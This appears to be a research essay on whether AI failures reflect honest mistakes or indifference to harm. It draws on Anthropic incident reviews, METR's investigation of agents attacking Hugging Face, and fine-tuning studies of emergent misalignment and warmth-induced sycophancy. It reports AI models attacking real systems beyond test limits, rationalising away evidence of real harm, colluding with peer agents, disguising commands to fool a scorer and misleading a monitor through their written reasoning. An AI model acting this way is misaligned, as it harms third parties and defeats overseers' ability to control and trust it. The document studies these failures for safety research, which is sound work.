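After OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs of its own security tests. In the runs that went wrong, Claude was playing capture-the-flag, an exercise in which a model must break into a made-up company's computers and retrieve hidden information. Anthropic had told the models they were in a simulation and set no limits on where they could look. The models could reach the internet because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the firm that provided the tests.

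The review found three incidents, involving six runs. Anthropic found a fourth in August while collecting transcripts for METR. Its original search had missed some runs with internet access. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as severe.

Two of the four are the incidents described earlier, in which Opus 4.7 mistook a real company for part of the exercise and an internal research model mistook the internet for a replica. Anthropic is most concerned about the incident involving Claude Mythos 5. This model decided to publish a malicious software package on PyPI, a public library from which programmers install code. Early in the run, it reasoned that this would be an attack on the real internet and "NOT okay". It then persuaded itself that the internet was simulated, partly because the computers showed the year as 2026.

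Publishing the package took a lot of effort. Mythos 5 needed an email address to register, so it tried to get a phone number to set one up, then looked for money to pay for the number. It eventually found a free email service. Fifteen outside systems installed the package before PyPI removed it within an hour, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database. Anthropic believes all 15 belonged to security firms checking new packages for malware, so the damage could have been much worse.

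### Supplying the missing fact

Anthropic's researchers went back to chosen points in these records, changed what the model had just seen, and let it continue from there many times. If Mythos 5 had only mistaken the real internet for a simulation, evidence that the internet was real should have stopped it.

Researchers gave Mythos 5 moderately strong evidence that its target was real by adding technical signs of a real system just before it committed to the plan. The share of reruns in which it said the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it acted outside its test environment about as often as before. In one rerun it said that this looked like either the real package index or a very complete simulation, and that it was "proceeding regardless". Telling it bluntly that the system was on the public internet did stop it from uploading the package by its original route, although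 in 22% of those reruns it looked for a simulated way to upload it.

| Model | What the researchers added | Reruns in which the model went on |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Nothing | About 45% |
| Mythos 5 | Technical signs that the internet was real | About 45% |
| Mythos 5 | A plain statement that the system was on the public internet | 0% by the original route |
| Internal research model | Nothing | 94.5% |
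| Internal research model | A sentence in its own reasoning stating that the target was real | 0% |
| Opus 4.7 | Nothing | About 69% |
| Opus 4.7 | A record showing that the company had existed for years | About 67% |
| Opus 4.7 | A notice on the company's system forbidding access | About 23%, mostly just reading |
| Opus 4.7 | A note from the operator forbidding access | 0% |

Mythos 5's results fit neither an innocent mistake nor complete indifference. A system that is unsure whether its target is real should multiply the possible harm by the chance that the target is real. Suppose uploading the package is worth 5 points to the system's goal and would do 100 points of harm on the real internet. A system that gives harm its full weight would stop once it estimated more than a 5% chance that the internet was real. If it gave harm a weight of 0.1, it would continue until the chance passed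 50%, and with a weight just above 0.05 it would stop only when almost certain.

Mythos 5 behaved much like the last of these systems. When the researchers questioned it during the run, it put the chance that its target was real at 5%. When they asked why it was going ahead anyway, it lowered its estimate to 1–2% or less. Across many such exchanges, it withdrew its admission of possible harm 56% of the time and stopped or limited its actions only 7% of the time. A low weight on harm could explain this, but so could a very strong drive to finish the task, which would move the switching point in the same direction. The model may also have learned a rule against attacking systems it knows are real, without giving any weight to harm when it is unsure.

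The results for Opus 4.7 show that an investigator could easily supply the wrong fact. The model had already identified the company as real, so more evidence of that made no difference, and a researcher who stopped there might have called it indifferent. But its mistake was about whether it had permission, and once it recognized that it did not, it mostly left the company alone.

Stopping does not prove concern for people either. The notice and the operator's note both forbade access, so Opus 4.7 may have stopped out of obedience. A better test of concern would include information about who would be hurt, but no prohibition.

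The timing of a reminder also affects whether the model stops. When the researchers reminded Mythos 5 which systems were in scope, it stopped 90% of the time if the reminder was the last thing it had seen, but only 40% of the time if it had taken three more turns since then. Anthropic calls this a momentum effect and saw it in all three incidents it studied in depth. An investigator could therefore reach opposite conclusions about the same model by placing the same reminder a few turns earlier or later.

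### Repeating the run

A slip should happen in only some runs, whereas a tendency should recur. Error-incoherence is the share of a model's error that comes from such inconsistency. All four of Opus 4.7's runs ended in an attack on the same company, so chance is a poor explanation. But a mistake can recur as consistently as indifference. When researchers replayed the internal research model's attempt to work out where it was, it wrongly concluded that it was in a simulation 75% of the time.

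Repetition is more useful for checking good behaviour. In July, Anthropic was encouraged that the internal model had stopped by itself after recognising a real company. The September experiments replayed the incident from that moment, with up to ten more actions allowed, and the model backed off in 5.5% of the reruns. It never backed off when the researchers replaced the company's name with a fictional one, so evidence of a real victim made some difference, but usually not enough to stop the model.

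The 5.5% figure is more reassuring if the model's decisions are independent of each other. If the model had a new 5.5% chance of stopping every ten actions, it would have a 57% chance of continuing past 100 actions, but only a 6% chance of continuing past 500. If a model that continues once tends to continue again, it might never stop. Anthropic does not know which case is closer to the truth.

An investigator also has to decide what counts as a repeat. The six runs that Anthropic first reported were about 0.004% of those it reviewed, but most of the others probably didn't combine open internet access with a task that the model couldn't complete as intended, so the low rate may not mean that the six were freak accidents. In simulated exercises that Anthropic built to combine an impossible task with mixed signals about whether the exercise was real, Mythos 5 did something severely harmful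 in 82% of 150 runs. That figure probably overstates the danger, because an automated auditor was trying to provoke bad behaviour.

### Changing what is rewarded

In two of Anthropic's incidents, the model had lost access to its intended target and had no way to give up. The internal research model's target shut down automatically after 24 hours. The early version of Opus 4.6 broke its own target by accident and tried to abandon the task, but the command for doing so didn't work. It tried to abandon the task seven more times during the run, and between attempts it got into a third party's computer and read someone's personal information.

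Anthropic tested how much this mattered by adding instructions that let the internal model end a broken task without penalty if it gave a valid reason. When Anthropic replayed the task from the point where the model's target disappeared, the model quit within four turns every time. When the replay began later, while the model was debating whether the internet was real, it quit within ten turns only 40% of the time.

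These results are good evidence that the attack was a means to finish the task, not an end in itself, which makes it amoral rather than immoral in the terms used earlier. They are weaker evidence of concern for other people. Anthropic concludes that the model was at least somewhat hesitant to attack systems that might be real, but an indifferent model would also leave if leaving had no downside and there was little left to gain by staying.

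A useful version of this test would attach a small score penalty to stopping and then increase it. If a model accepts a lower score to avoid hurting a stranger, that is hard to explain unless the model gives some weight to harm. Anthropic's offer removed the penalty, so the test did not measure how much of its score the model would give up to avoid harm.

### Reading what a model had worked out

Shah and colleagues proposed distinguishing mistakes from misalignment by what the AI system knows. Investigators can look for evidence of this knowledge in the model's chain of thought (the reasoning it writes out as it works), its answers to questions, or the activity inside the network.

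Mythos 5 made its mistake even though it was clearly able to interpret the evidence. Anthropic showed separate copies of the model each result from the incident by itself, and the copies judged 79% of the results to be likely signs of a real system. During the incident, the model clearly described the evidence as real in only about 1% of its actions. The internal research model had the same problem to a lesser degree. It labelled 31% of the evidence as real while it was trying to decide, but a separate copy labelled 66% as real.

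Mythos 5 also became less likely to acknowledge a possible effect on the real world as it became more committed to its plan. It did so in about 88% of its answers shortly after choosing the plan, and in almost none by the time it published the package. It admitted possible harm about twice as often when researchers told it that its answer was a private note (27%, compared with 13% otherwise). A model that was honestly mistaken would have no obvious reason to answer differently in private.

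The internal evidence is weaker. Anthropic used natural language autoencoders, tools that turn a network's activity into a written description. In its reasoning for 234 actions, Mythos 5 mentioned that the environment was simulated. In 44 of those cases, the tool's description suggested that the environment was real, but these tools can produce false descriptions. Some descriptions also included "building a justification for continuing", but a model writing an argument for continuing might lead to that description whether or not the argument is sincere.

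Anthropic found no sign that Mythos 5 was explicitly aware of misleading anyone. The best explanation may be that its drive to finish the task distorted its estimate of the harm. The formula G − w × H treats the estimate of harm as independent of the goal, but the two are not independent in a system that leans towards whatever belief lets it continue. People do this too, and others often still hold them responsible, as they would a driver who didn't see a cyclist because he never looked in the mirror. Mythos 5 never systematically tested whether the internet was real, which Anthropic calls negligent.

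Written reasoning can also mislead whoever reads it. When Anthropic had an AI monitor check the record of the Mythos 5 incident, the monitor flagged only about 1% of the model's actions because it accepted the reasoning's repeated claim that everything was simulated. When the researchers removed the reasoning and left only the actions and their results, the monitor flagged about half.

### One went on, one talked itself round, and one stopped

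Anthropic's July account describes three models that had been told they were in a simulation and found signs that they were not. Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was real and continued. Mythos 5 noticed the signs but persuaded itself to dismiss them. The internal research model, the newest of the three, eventually stopped. Anthropic suggested that more advanced models may respond better, but warned that this was not a controlled comparison. It therefore can't establish that the models shared an error and differed only in their restraint.

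The later experiments make the comparison look much weaker. Opus 4.7 was wrong about permission, while the other two models were wrong about reality. The models also had different tasks, evidence and training, and the internal model's decision to stop was probably luck.

Anthropic got closer to a fair comparison by giving nine models the same three records and letting each take the next turn. A model's restraint could vary widely from one record to another. Opus 5 always declined to continue Mythos 5's plan, declined about half the time in Opus 4.7's record, and almost never declined at the chosen point in the internal model's record. Mythos 5.1 was more consistent, declining about 75% to 85% of the time in all three.

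The evidence on Opus 4.7 comes closest to holding the error constant. When the researchers asked about the target just before the critical step, nearly every model acknowledged almost every time that it was real. Yet the share of turns on which the models declined to proceed ranged from about 17% for Opus 4.7 to about 82% for Mythos 5.1. Such a large difference between models that share a belief about the target is good evidence that they differ in something besides knowledge. They may differ in concern for the company, or in whether they thought they had permission. They were also continuing another model's work for a single turn, and may behave differently in a run of their own.

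Simulated exercises have a different weakness, which is that the model may recognize the simulation. Whenever Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in Anthropic's recreated capture-the-flag exercise, it reasoned as if either the whole environment or the people in it were fake, and this time it was right. A model that acts harmfully only when it correctly believes that no real people are involved might be safe, unless it forms that belief too easily.

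A separate incident suggests that Anthropic's misconfigured tests can't explain all of Mythos 5's behaviour. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the model also took unauthorised actions on the live internet during testing by the UK AI Security Institute, which had deliberately given it internet access.

### The attack on Hugging Face

The agents that attacked Hugging Face are a clearer case of a system that recognises a limit and ignores it. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is by two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. It covers 7 to 13 July, when OpenAI was running a security benchmark called ExploitGym. Each agent had to use one particular flaw in a piece of software to obtain a flag. The benchmark's creators estimate that 30–40%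 of the tasks can't be solved this way.

OpenAI meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 of them found a way to leave messages for each other and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 later took part in the attack. Roughly 95% of the agents involved were instances of an unreleased research model, and the rest were instances of GPT-5.6 Sol.

METR found that agents realised the attack was outside their task and unethical. They joined because they thought it would help the group's research into cheating, and because they were generally inclined to help their peers. Of 533 agents that had been using the message board for at least four hours before the attack began, over 90% joined. At least one agent refused after concluding that another agent's activity was malicious, which shows that an agent in the same situation could recognise the problem and act on it.

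The 700 agents cannot be counted as independent trials, because they read each other's messages, gave each other assignments, and pressured those that hesitated to take risks for the group. Their agreement may reflect their influence on each other as much as what each would have done alone.

#### A mistake about the scoring

The agents were also mistaken about how they would be scored. Within hours, they had found a way to work out the flag for any task without using the intended flaw, but they believed that an automated scorer would read their transcripts and reject a flag obtained this way. They seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how to fool that scorer. As far as METR understands, OpenAI used no such check, so the agents could have submitted the flags and received full marks.

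If someone had told the agents how the scoring really worked, most of them would probably have had no reason to continue. They would have cheated on the benchmark and left Hugging Face alone, but they would have been no more concerned about Hugging Face than before. Supplying a missing fact can stop an indifferent system if the fact changes what the system expects to gain, so a test for indifference has to supply a fact about harm that doesn't change the expected reward.

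The incident may therefore be another example of compounding. The mistake gave the agents a reason to attack, and their disregard for the limits of the task let them act on it. If they had respected those limits, their false belief about scoring would have lost them some marks and hurt nobody else.

#### Considerate towards each other

The agents cared about more than their own scores. Many ran experiments that could ruin their own task so that others could learn from the result, and one called this altruistic in its reasoning. They also developed rules for shared work, including holds and vetoes. Before replacing another agent's missing file, one agent waited, announced a countdown, and went ahead only when nobody objected.

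The agents didn't always follow these rules, but they could clearly understand a limit and consider others' interests. In the formula, w is a single number, but these agents seem to have given considerable weight to each other's interests and very little to those of the company they were attacking.

Training may partly explain this. A researcher told the investigators that the agents had learned to collaborate with other agents in certain cases, so they may have treated messages from their peers as legitimate instructions. That would be a mistake about authority, somewhat like Opus 4.7's mistake about permission. But the agents also recognised that the attack was out of scope, which makes the mistake a weaker excuse.

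Restraint can be as ambiguous as participation. One agent gave up a plan to interfere with the scorer and deleted what it had prepared. It reasoned that the plan had less than a 5% chance of helping and perhaps more than a 20% chance of spoiling its own task. Someone who saw only the deletion might have thought the agent had decided the plan was wrong.

### What the investigators could not check

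METR could apply only one of the four tests to most of the attackers. OpenAI had deactivated the research model and restricted access to it, so the investigators couldn't repeat its runs, correct its beliefs or change its rewards. They had to rely on about 1,300 transcripts and the messages.

In at least 96 of those transcripts, or about 7%, the agents had disguised some of their actions, so that the record showed one command while the computer ran another. All the examples METR found were small and obvious trials. The agents' stated aim was always to fool the automated scorer rather than people, and they seemed uninterested in altering their written reasoning. METR cannot rule out that it missed better forgeries. Most of the transcripts were also missing a small amount of activity.

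OpenAI chose the dates and questions for the investigation and could remove non-public information from the report. It limited quotations from the agents' raw reasoning to 30 snippets, so METR had to paraphrase others. METR states that, apart from the omissions it marks, nothing important to its conclusions is missing. The agreed scope excluded how training had produced the behaviour, which matters a great deal for deciding whether the two failures share a cause.

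The investigators had six days on site and far more text than they could read. They gave most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind about 5% of the attackers. It made mistakes that they did not catch for some time, and it often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was reading. In one case, an agent used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's code under an innocent description, and GPT-5.6 Sol's summary did not make clear that this was deceptive. METR did not notice GPT-5.6 Sol lying, but isn't confident that it would have noticed.

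In a very large incident, a summary that makes an agent's reasons sound better than they were will make indifference look like an honest mistake. The investigators checked what they could by hand, but they think they could not have finished the work in the time available without AI.

The Decoder reports that METR wants AI companies to log such incidents systematically and investigate the most serious ones in more depth, ideally with independent researchers. These investigations would ask what motives drove the behaviour and how training and deployment produced them. Anthropic has agreed to let METR investigate its four incidents for at least eight weeks, with access to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and to employees, who may share confidential information. In July, Anthropic had also said it was discussing letting METR sample from the models involved, which would allow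 outsiders to repeat the runs and change the facts themselves. METR's report of 5 November on how Anthropic uses AI in its own research is separate from this investigation, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

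## Whether training that changes one failure changes the other

METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack did not cover how training produced the agents' behaviour. Researchers can study that more directly by training a model to fail in one way and checking whether it also fails in the other. If such training often produces both failures, as Acemoglu suspects, systems with both will be more common than if the failures arose independently. Most of these experiments use fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model on a smaller set of examples.

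### Insecure code and broad misbehaviour

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned language models to write insecure code, and the models also began to behave badly in conversations that had nothing to do with code. The researchers called this emergent misalignment and published a version of the work in Nature the following year. They had trained the models on 6,000 requests for Python code, each paired with a reply containing a security flaw that the user had not asked for and was not warned about. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports that the resulting models praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice.

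Betley's team also trained two comparison groups of models, and neither became broadly misaligned. One group was trained on secure code. The other was trained on the same insecure replies, but with users who asked for insecure code for a legitimate reason, such as teaching a class about security.

The second comparison is more informative because both sets of models learned to produce the same faulty code. If faulty output were enough to cause the wider misbehaviour, both should have shown it. Betley and colleagues suggested that the difference comes from what the code implies about its author. A teacher's assistant who supplies insecure code for a lesson is being helpful, while a programmer who slips the same code to an unsuspecting customer either wants to hurt the customer or doesn't care. In the formula G − w × H, only the programmer's behaviour suggests a low w.

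A low w doesn't fully explain some of the misbehaviour, though. An indifferent system would have no particular reason to praise Nazis, so these models sometimes look more immoral than amoral. The experiments are better evidence that training on faulty work can change how a model treats harm than that it makes a model indifferent.

### How far the explanation from intent holds

Dubiński and colleagues retested the models trained on insecure code that users had requested for legitimate reasons. They asked the usual test questions, such as "How do I make a quick buck?", but added wording like that of the training requests, in which the user was preparing materials for a class. The GPT-4.1 models gave misaligned answers 7.1% of the time with this wording and almost never without it. One model, asked about gender roles, answered that women belong in the kitchen. GPT-4.1 models trained on secure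 code had a misalignment rate near zero with either wording.

In GPT-4.1, a legitimate reason therefore mostly confined the misbehaviour to conversations that resembled the training, rather than preventing it entirely. In GPT-4o, the same wording produced misaligned answers only 0.3% of the time, so Betley's original conclusion still holds fairly well for that model.

The position paper *Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence* (2026) reports experiments that trained models on unusual but harmless preferences, some aesthetic and others scatological. Among coherent answers to the test questions, 5.88% were misaligned after the aesthetic training and 4.52% after the scatological training. An earlier study had found a rate of 4.01% after training on deliberately misaligned code. If training on harmless preferences can have an effect of that size, implied bad intent can't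 be the only cause, and small effects may only show that unusual training disturbs a model's behaviour.

In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), training on risky financial advice had a much larger effect, raising Llama-3.3-70B's rate of misaligned answers from 0% to 40.7%. But results vary widely between models. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that Betley's team saw the strongest effects in GPT-4o and a coding version of Qwen2.5. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) cites a finding that, in the Llama-3 and Qwen-2.5 families, training on insecure code causes misalignment only in versions built for coding.

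The rates also depend on what researchers count. A model that has learned to give risky financial advice will probably recommend something risky when asked how to make a quick buck, but the failure hasn't spread to a new subject. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* therefore counts only answers outside the field of the training data. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) tested eight models on thirteen datasets and found that models with similar overall rates could misbehave in very different ways. It found no clear relationship with model size.

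### Wrong advice about cars, health and law

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI tested whether other kinds of faulty work have the same effect. They had GPT-4o write 6,000 questions in each of eight fields (health, law, education, careers, personal finance, car maintenance, mathematics and science), with a correct answer, an obviously wrong answer and a subtly wrong answer to each. Fine-tuning GPT-4o on wrong answers in any of these fields made it broadly misaligned, while fine-tuning on correct answers did not. For example, after training on bad advice about cars, it suggested a bank robbery, a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting to a user who needed money quickly.

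Training on subtly wrong answers led to slightly more misalignment than training on obviously wrong ones. This fits the explanation from intent, since telling someone never to see a doctor sounds like a joke, while a plausible error sounds more like deception. But the grading may also have contributed, because models trained on obvious errors gave more absurd or satirical answers, which the researchers classed as incoherent rather than misaligned.

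GPT-4o was able to write the correct answers, so the training rewarded it for saying things it could have recognised as wrong. The result therefore doesn't establish that a defect in one field causes indifference everywhere. A medical student who learns from an outdated textbook will also give bad advice, but has no reason to care less about patients, and the experiment provides little evidence about honest errors of that kind.

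Wang and colleagues also trained the model o3-mini with reinforcement learning, which scores each answer instead of providing an example to copy. When they rewarded wrong answers, the model again became misaligned, and its written reasoning sometimes mentioned taking on a "bad boy" persona. Because a score contains far less information than a written example, the researchers suspect that the model already had some representation of bad characters, which the training only had to strengthen.

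#### Characters inside the model

They looked for this representation with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a network's activity into features that people can try to interpret. One feature, which they named the "toxic persona", was active on the speech of morally dubious characters. Strengthening it made ordinary GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it suppressed misbehaviour in the misaligned models. Several other influential features related to sarcasm.

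Their explanation begins with a model's original training, when it learns to imitate many kinds of characters found in the text. Bad advice about cars is the sort of thing a villain or a sarcastic character might say. Fine-tuning on such advice strengthens the model's tendency to imitate these characters, because imitating them makes the advice easier to predict, and the model takes on the rest of their behaviour too. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar features in four open-weight models. They searched a million web documents for text linked to those features and found recurring stories about villains and domination.

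Under this explanation, the two failures share a cause but remain separate. Wang and colleagues found that strengthening the toxic persona feature led GPT-4o to recommend more illegal acts, but not to make more factual errors. Strengthening a feature for sarcasm and satire did cause factual errors. Bad training can apparently activate both features, but researchers can change one kind of behaviour without the other. This is evidence against the view that defect and indifference are one failure, although Wang and colleagues say they understand only to a limited extent how the features produce the behaviour.

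### Learning to cheat, with and without permission

Companies don't usually train models on deliberately bad advice, but a model can discover reward hacking by accident during ordinary training, which makes it a more realistic danger. Wang and colleagues found that models trained to cheat on real coding problems scored 0% on their main test of misalignment. But the models also became more deceptive, made up more information and did more to sabotage human oversight. Making things up is normally a defect, while sabotage suggests disregard for the people in charge, so this result is some of the better evidence that one realistic flaw in training can produce both failures.

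In 2025, Anthropic researchers led by Monte MacDiarmid studied reward hacking in the company's production training. They also tried inoculation prompting, in which the training instructions tell the model that it may cheat on the coding tasks. Dubiński and colleagues report that this substantially reduced emergent misalignment. Cheating still earned a high score, but because the model had permission to cheat, it was no longer defying anyone's wishes.

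The result resembles Betley's comparison with the coding teacher. In both, the model learned to do the same faulty work, but a change in framing limited how far the bad behaviour spread. A company that can't remove every flaw from its training tasks might therefore still prevent some of the resulting indifference.

Dubiński and colleagues found limits to this method in smaller experiments. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on wrong answers to trivia questions, with an instruction that asked for wrong answers. When they later repeated that instruction with unrelated questions, 11.6% of the answers were misaligned if the model had been trained on its own wrong answers, and 21.6% if it had been trained on another model's. The model trained on its own answers showed no misalignment when given a similarly worded but harmless instruction.

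Adding good examples can hide a problem in the same way. Dubiński and colleagues trained models on a mix of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations. Even when 90% of the mix was insecure code, fewer than 0.4% of GPT-4o's answers and 2.1% of GPT-4.1's were misaligned on the standard questions. When the researchers asked for the answers in the form of code, the rates rose to 25.0% and 43.3%. A company that tests only with ordinary conversation could wrongly conclude that the insecure code had not made the model misaligned.

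### Do misaligned models also become less competent?

Most experiments so far train models on faulty work and test them for harmful behaviour. They also provide some evidence about whether models stay competent outside the field they were trained in. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* found that all eight models gave less coherent answers and that some also lost capabilities. Betley's misaligned models scored only 47.4% on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods.

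A low score on such a test doesn't prove that a model has lost knowledge, because a model that has started to lie will also give false answers. In the experiment with risky financial advice, Llama-3.3-70B's honesty score fell from 56.3% to 46.2% on MASK, a test of whether a model contradicts its own stated beliefs under pressure. So at least some of the false statements that follow this kind of training may come from dishonesty rather than ignorance.

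Training can also make a model misaligned without making it less competent, so it can produce the competent, indifferent kind of system as well as the kind with both failures. In another experiment, Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on a set of recipes in which 20% were fish recipes with a poisonous ingredient and the rest were safe recipes without fish. The resulting model misbehaved in some conversations about fishing or the sea, but did as well as the original on TruthfulQA. Wang and colleagues cite a study in which models as small as 14 billion parameters gave misaligned answers 40% of the time while remaining 99% coherent.

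### Training models to sound warm

Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, found that training models to sound warm can make them less accurate. So even if bad training can make a model both less caring and less accurate, training it to be more caring may not make it more accurate.

Researchers told GPT-4o to rewrite the replies in 1,617 real ChatGPT conversations in a warmer style without changing the facts. They then fine-tuned five models, from the small Llama-8b to GPT-4o, on the rewritten conversations and tested each model before and after.

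| Test | What it covers | Increase in errors after warmth training |
|---|---|---|
| MedQA | Medical knowledge | 8.6 percentage points |
| TruthfulQA | Common falsehoods | 8.4 points |
| Disinfo | Conspiracy theories | 5.4 points |
| TriviaQA | General facts | 4.9 points |

The average increase was 7.43 points on questions without any personal context, below the range of 10 to 30 points that Ibrahim and colleagues give in their summary. The gap between the warm and original models grew to 11.9 points when users mentioned feeling sad. It was 11 points when users stated a false belief, because warm models were more likely to agree with it.

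The study included several checks on whether warmth was really responsible:

- **General ability:** Warm models did about as well as the originals on tests of broad knowledge and mathematics, except that Llama-8b lost 8.6 points on the knowledge test.
- **Refusals:** Warm and original models refused harmful requests at similar rates.
- **Length:** Warm models gave shorter answers, but allowing for this still left an increase in errors of 6.99 points.
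- **Cold training:** The researchers fine-tuned three of the models on the same conversations in a blunt, unemotional style. Their error rates ranged from 3 points higher than the originals' to 13 points lower.

Simply instructing models to be warm, without any new training, also tended to reduce accuracy, although the effect was smaller and less consistent.

### A dispute over the cause

In October 2026, Shi, Mehreen and colleagues argued in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability* that the loss of accuracy came more from the training data than from the warmth. They assembled 15,870 conversations from the same source and fine-tuned three small models on two versions, one with warm replies and one with the original replies. The table shows the results, in percentage points of accuracy, on three of the tests that Ibrahim and colleagues had also used.

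| Model | Training replies | TruthfulQA | TriviaQA | MedQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Original | −9 | −2 | −2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Warm | −9 | −6 | −3 |
| Qwen3-8B | Original | −9 | −5 | −3 |
| Qwen3-8B | Warm | −6 | −9 | −4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (small version) | Original | −3 | −14 | −10 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (small version) | Warm | −2 | −5 | −9 |

The average loss was about 6 points with either kind of reply. Shi and colleagues attribute it to a mismatch between training on long conversations and testing mostly on single questions. For these models, comparing only the warm version with the untrained model would have made warmth seem responsible for damage that ordinary replies also caused.

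But Ibrahim and colleagues also trained cold models on the same conversations, and these mostly kept their accuracy, so the data alone can't explain their results. The difference may come partly from model size. Shi and colleagues used models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, and the smallest model in the earlier study was the only one that lost general knowledge. Shi and colleagues also trained on nearly ten times as many conversations, which could have done more damage by itself.

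Shi and colleagues' own results also suggest that tone matters. When they instructed GPT-4o-mini to be warm, without any training, its accuracy on TriviaQA fell from 73.2% to 62.0%, so training data can't be the reason for the drop. The same instruction raised Llama's score in mathematics from 39.0% to 64.6% but halved its score in medical reasoning, so the effect varies by model and task.

They then built a dataset that matched the tests more closely, with one version where every reply was warm and another where the tone suited the subject. In the second version, for example, replies to emotional questions were warm, while replies to users seeking agreement with a false claim were firm. Most of the loss of accuracy disappeared, but uniform warmth still lowered honesty on MASK in all three models, by 9 to 23 points. The models with a varied tone were 7 to 29 points more honest than the uniformly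 warm ones. The test had only 125 questions, but it suggests that constant warmth makes models less willing to contradict people.

### A warm tone is not concern for people

Neither study tested whether giving more weight to people's welfare makes a model less competent. In their 2025 preprint, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, Ibrahim and colleagues define warmth by whether a model's words lead users to infer good intentions. Their instructions for rewriting the replies asked for reassurance and an informal style, and specified that only the style should change, so someone with no concern for users' welfare could follow them fully.

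A doctor who cares about a frightened patient may speak gently, but she will still correct a dangerous mistake about a drug. In the formula, she gives a high weight to the harm a wrong belief could do. A warm model that agrees with the mistake spares the patient brief discomfort but does nothing about the greater danger.

The warm models' errors may even be closer to indifference than to defect. Most of these models still did well on general knowledge tests, so they may often have been able to answer correctly but put agreement ahead of accuracy. Ibrahim and colleagues similarly suggest that warmth training changes how a model balances accuracy against its other aims in conversation. But they did not show that the models could have correctly answered each question they got wrong, so some of the errors could be ordinary mistakes.

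A better experiment would train models to accept a lower score to prevent harm to users, without changing their tone. If these models became less accurate, that would be evidence that concern for people reduces competence. The warmth studies show only that training a model to seem caring can make it less useful to people who need accurate advice.

### Repairs that fix one failure and leave the other

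Fine-tuning can also reverse emergent misalignment. Wang and colleagues took a GPT-4o model that had become misaligned after training on insecure code and trained it on secure code. About 120 examples were enough to bring its misalignment score almost to zero. Training on correct health advice, which is unrelated to programming, worked nearly as well, leaving a score of 0.5%.

The model repaired by training on health advice was more likely to keep writing insecure code, the original defect, than the one repaired by training on secure code. A reviewer who saw only the improvement in the first model's conversation might have thought that both problems were solved.

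A repair can also work much better on one kind of bad behaviour than on another. In the experiment with risky financial advice, researchers directly adjusted the misaligned Llama model's internal activity to make it more honest. Its honesty score rose to between 74.6% and 79.4%, depending on the method, higher than before the bad training, but its rate of misaligned answers fell only from 40.7% to between 20.8% and 24.2%.

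Jha and colleagues argue that repairing a defect can make an indifferent model more dangerous. They extend their argument about made-up information to situational awareness, which is a model's understanding of its own circumstances, including where it is and what its actions affect. Better situational awareness should reduce a model's mistakes, but it may also help the model recognise when people are testing it. The model could then hide its abilities or behave well only until the test is over.

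Anthropic's internal research model mistook the internet for a replica, and better awareness of its situation might have stopped it. In a model that behaves well only when observed, the same improvement might make misbehaviour harder to find.

In the earlier model of harm per task, greater competence makes an indifferent system more harmful only if its successes do more damage on average than its errors. Jha and colleagues' argument therefore applies mainly to systems that can do great damage by succeeding.

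Jha and colleagues support their claims about these trade-offs with arguments rather than experiments. They propose measuring how often methods that reduce made-up information also improve the skills a model would need to scheme against its overseers. They also want to know whether greater situational awareness makes models better at deliberately underperforming on safety tests. An experiment on the second question would have to measure willingness as well as ability, because a model that could fool its testers might not try to.

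## Whether more capable systems fail less harmfully

A more capable AI system usually makes fewer mistakes, but if its objective is harmful, it is also better at pursuing that objective. Researchers can test which effect is larger by giving agents of different ability the same flawed objective and measuring the outcome that people intended.

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022), Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt tested nine flawed rewards in four simulations: road traffic, a COVID epidemic, blood glucose control for a diabetic patient, and the Atari game Riverraid. They trained each agent on a flawed reward and then scored it on the true one. They varied the agents' ability mainly by changing the size of their neural networks. The largest networks had between a hundred and ten thousand times as many parameters as the smallest.

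In one traffic simulation, the aim was to keep journeys short, but the reward measured average speed. Agents with small networks merged their cars onto the motorway and slowed the other traffic slightly. Agents with larger networks stopped their cars on the slip road and never merged. Motorway traffic no longer had to slow down, so average speed rose, but the average journey took much longer because some people were stuck.

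| Simulation | Flaw in the reward | Did the true score fall as networks grew? |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Too little weight on acceleration | No |
| Traffic | Too little weight on lane changes | Yes, suddenly |
| Traffic | Speed used in place of journey time | Yes, suddenly |
| Traffic | Speed measured only near the merge | Yes, suddenly |
| Epidemic | Too little weight on health | No |
| Epidemic | Political cost left out | Yes, suddenly |
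| Riverraid | Too little weight on smooth movement | No |
| Riverraid | Penalty for shooting | No |
| Blood glucose | Treatment cost left out | Yes, without a sudden shift |

The true score fell in five of the nine cases. In four of them, it fell sharply when the agent reached a particular size and switched to a different strategy, so a developer who had tested only smaller agents would have had little warning.

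A lower true score doesn't always mean more harm to people. In the epidemic simulation, the larger agent restricted social contact earlier, which kept both intensive-care use and the average level of restrictions low. It lost points because restrictions are unpopular before the public can see the danger, but many people would accept that unpopularity. In Riverraid, larger networks flew better when they had a reason not to shoot, and their true score did not fall.

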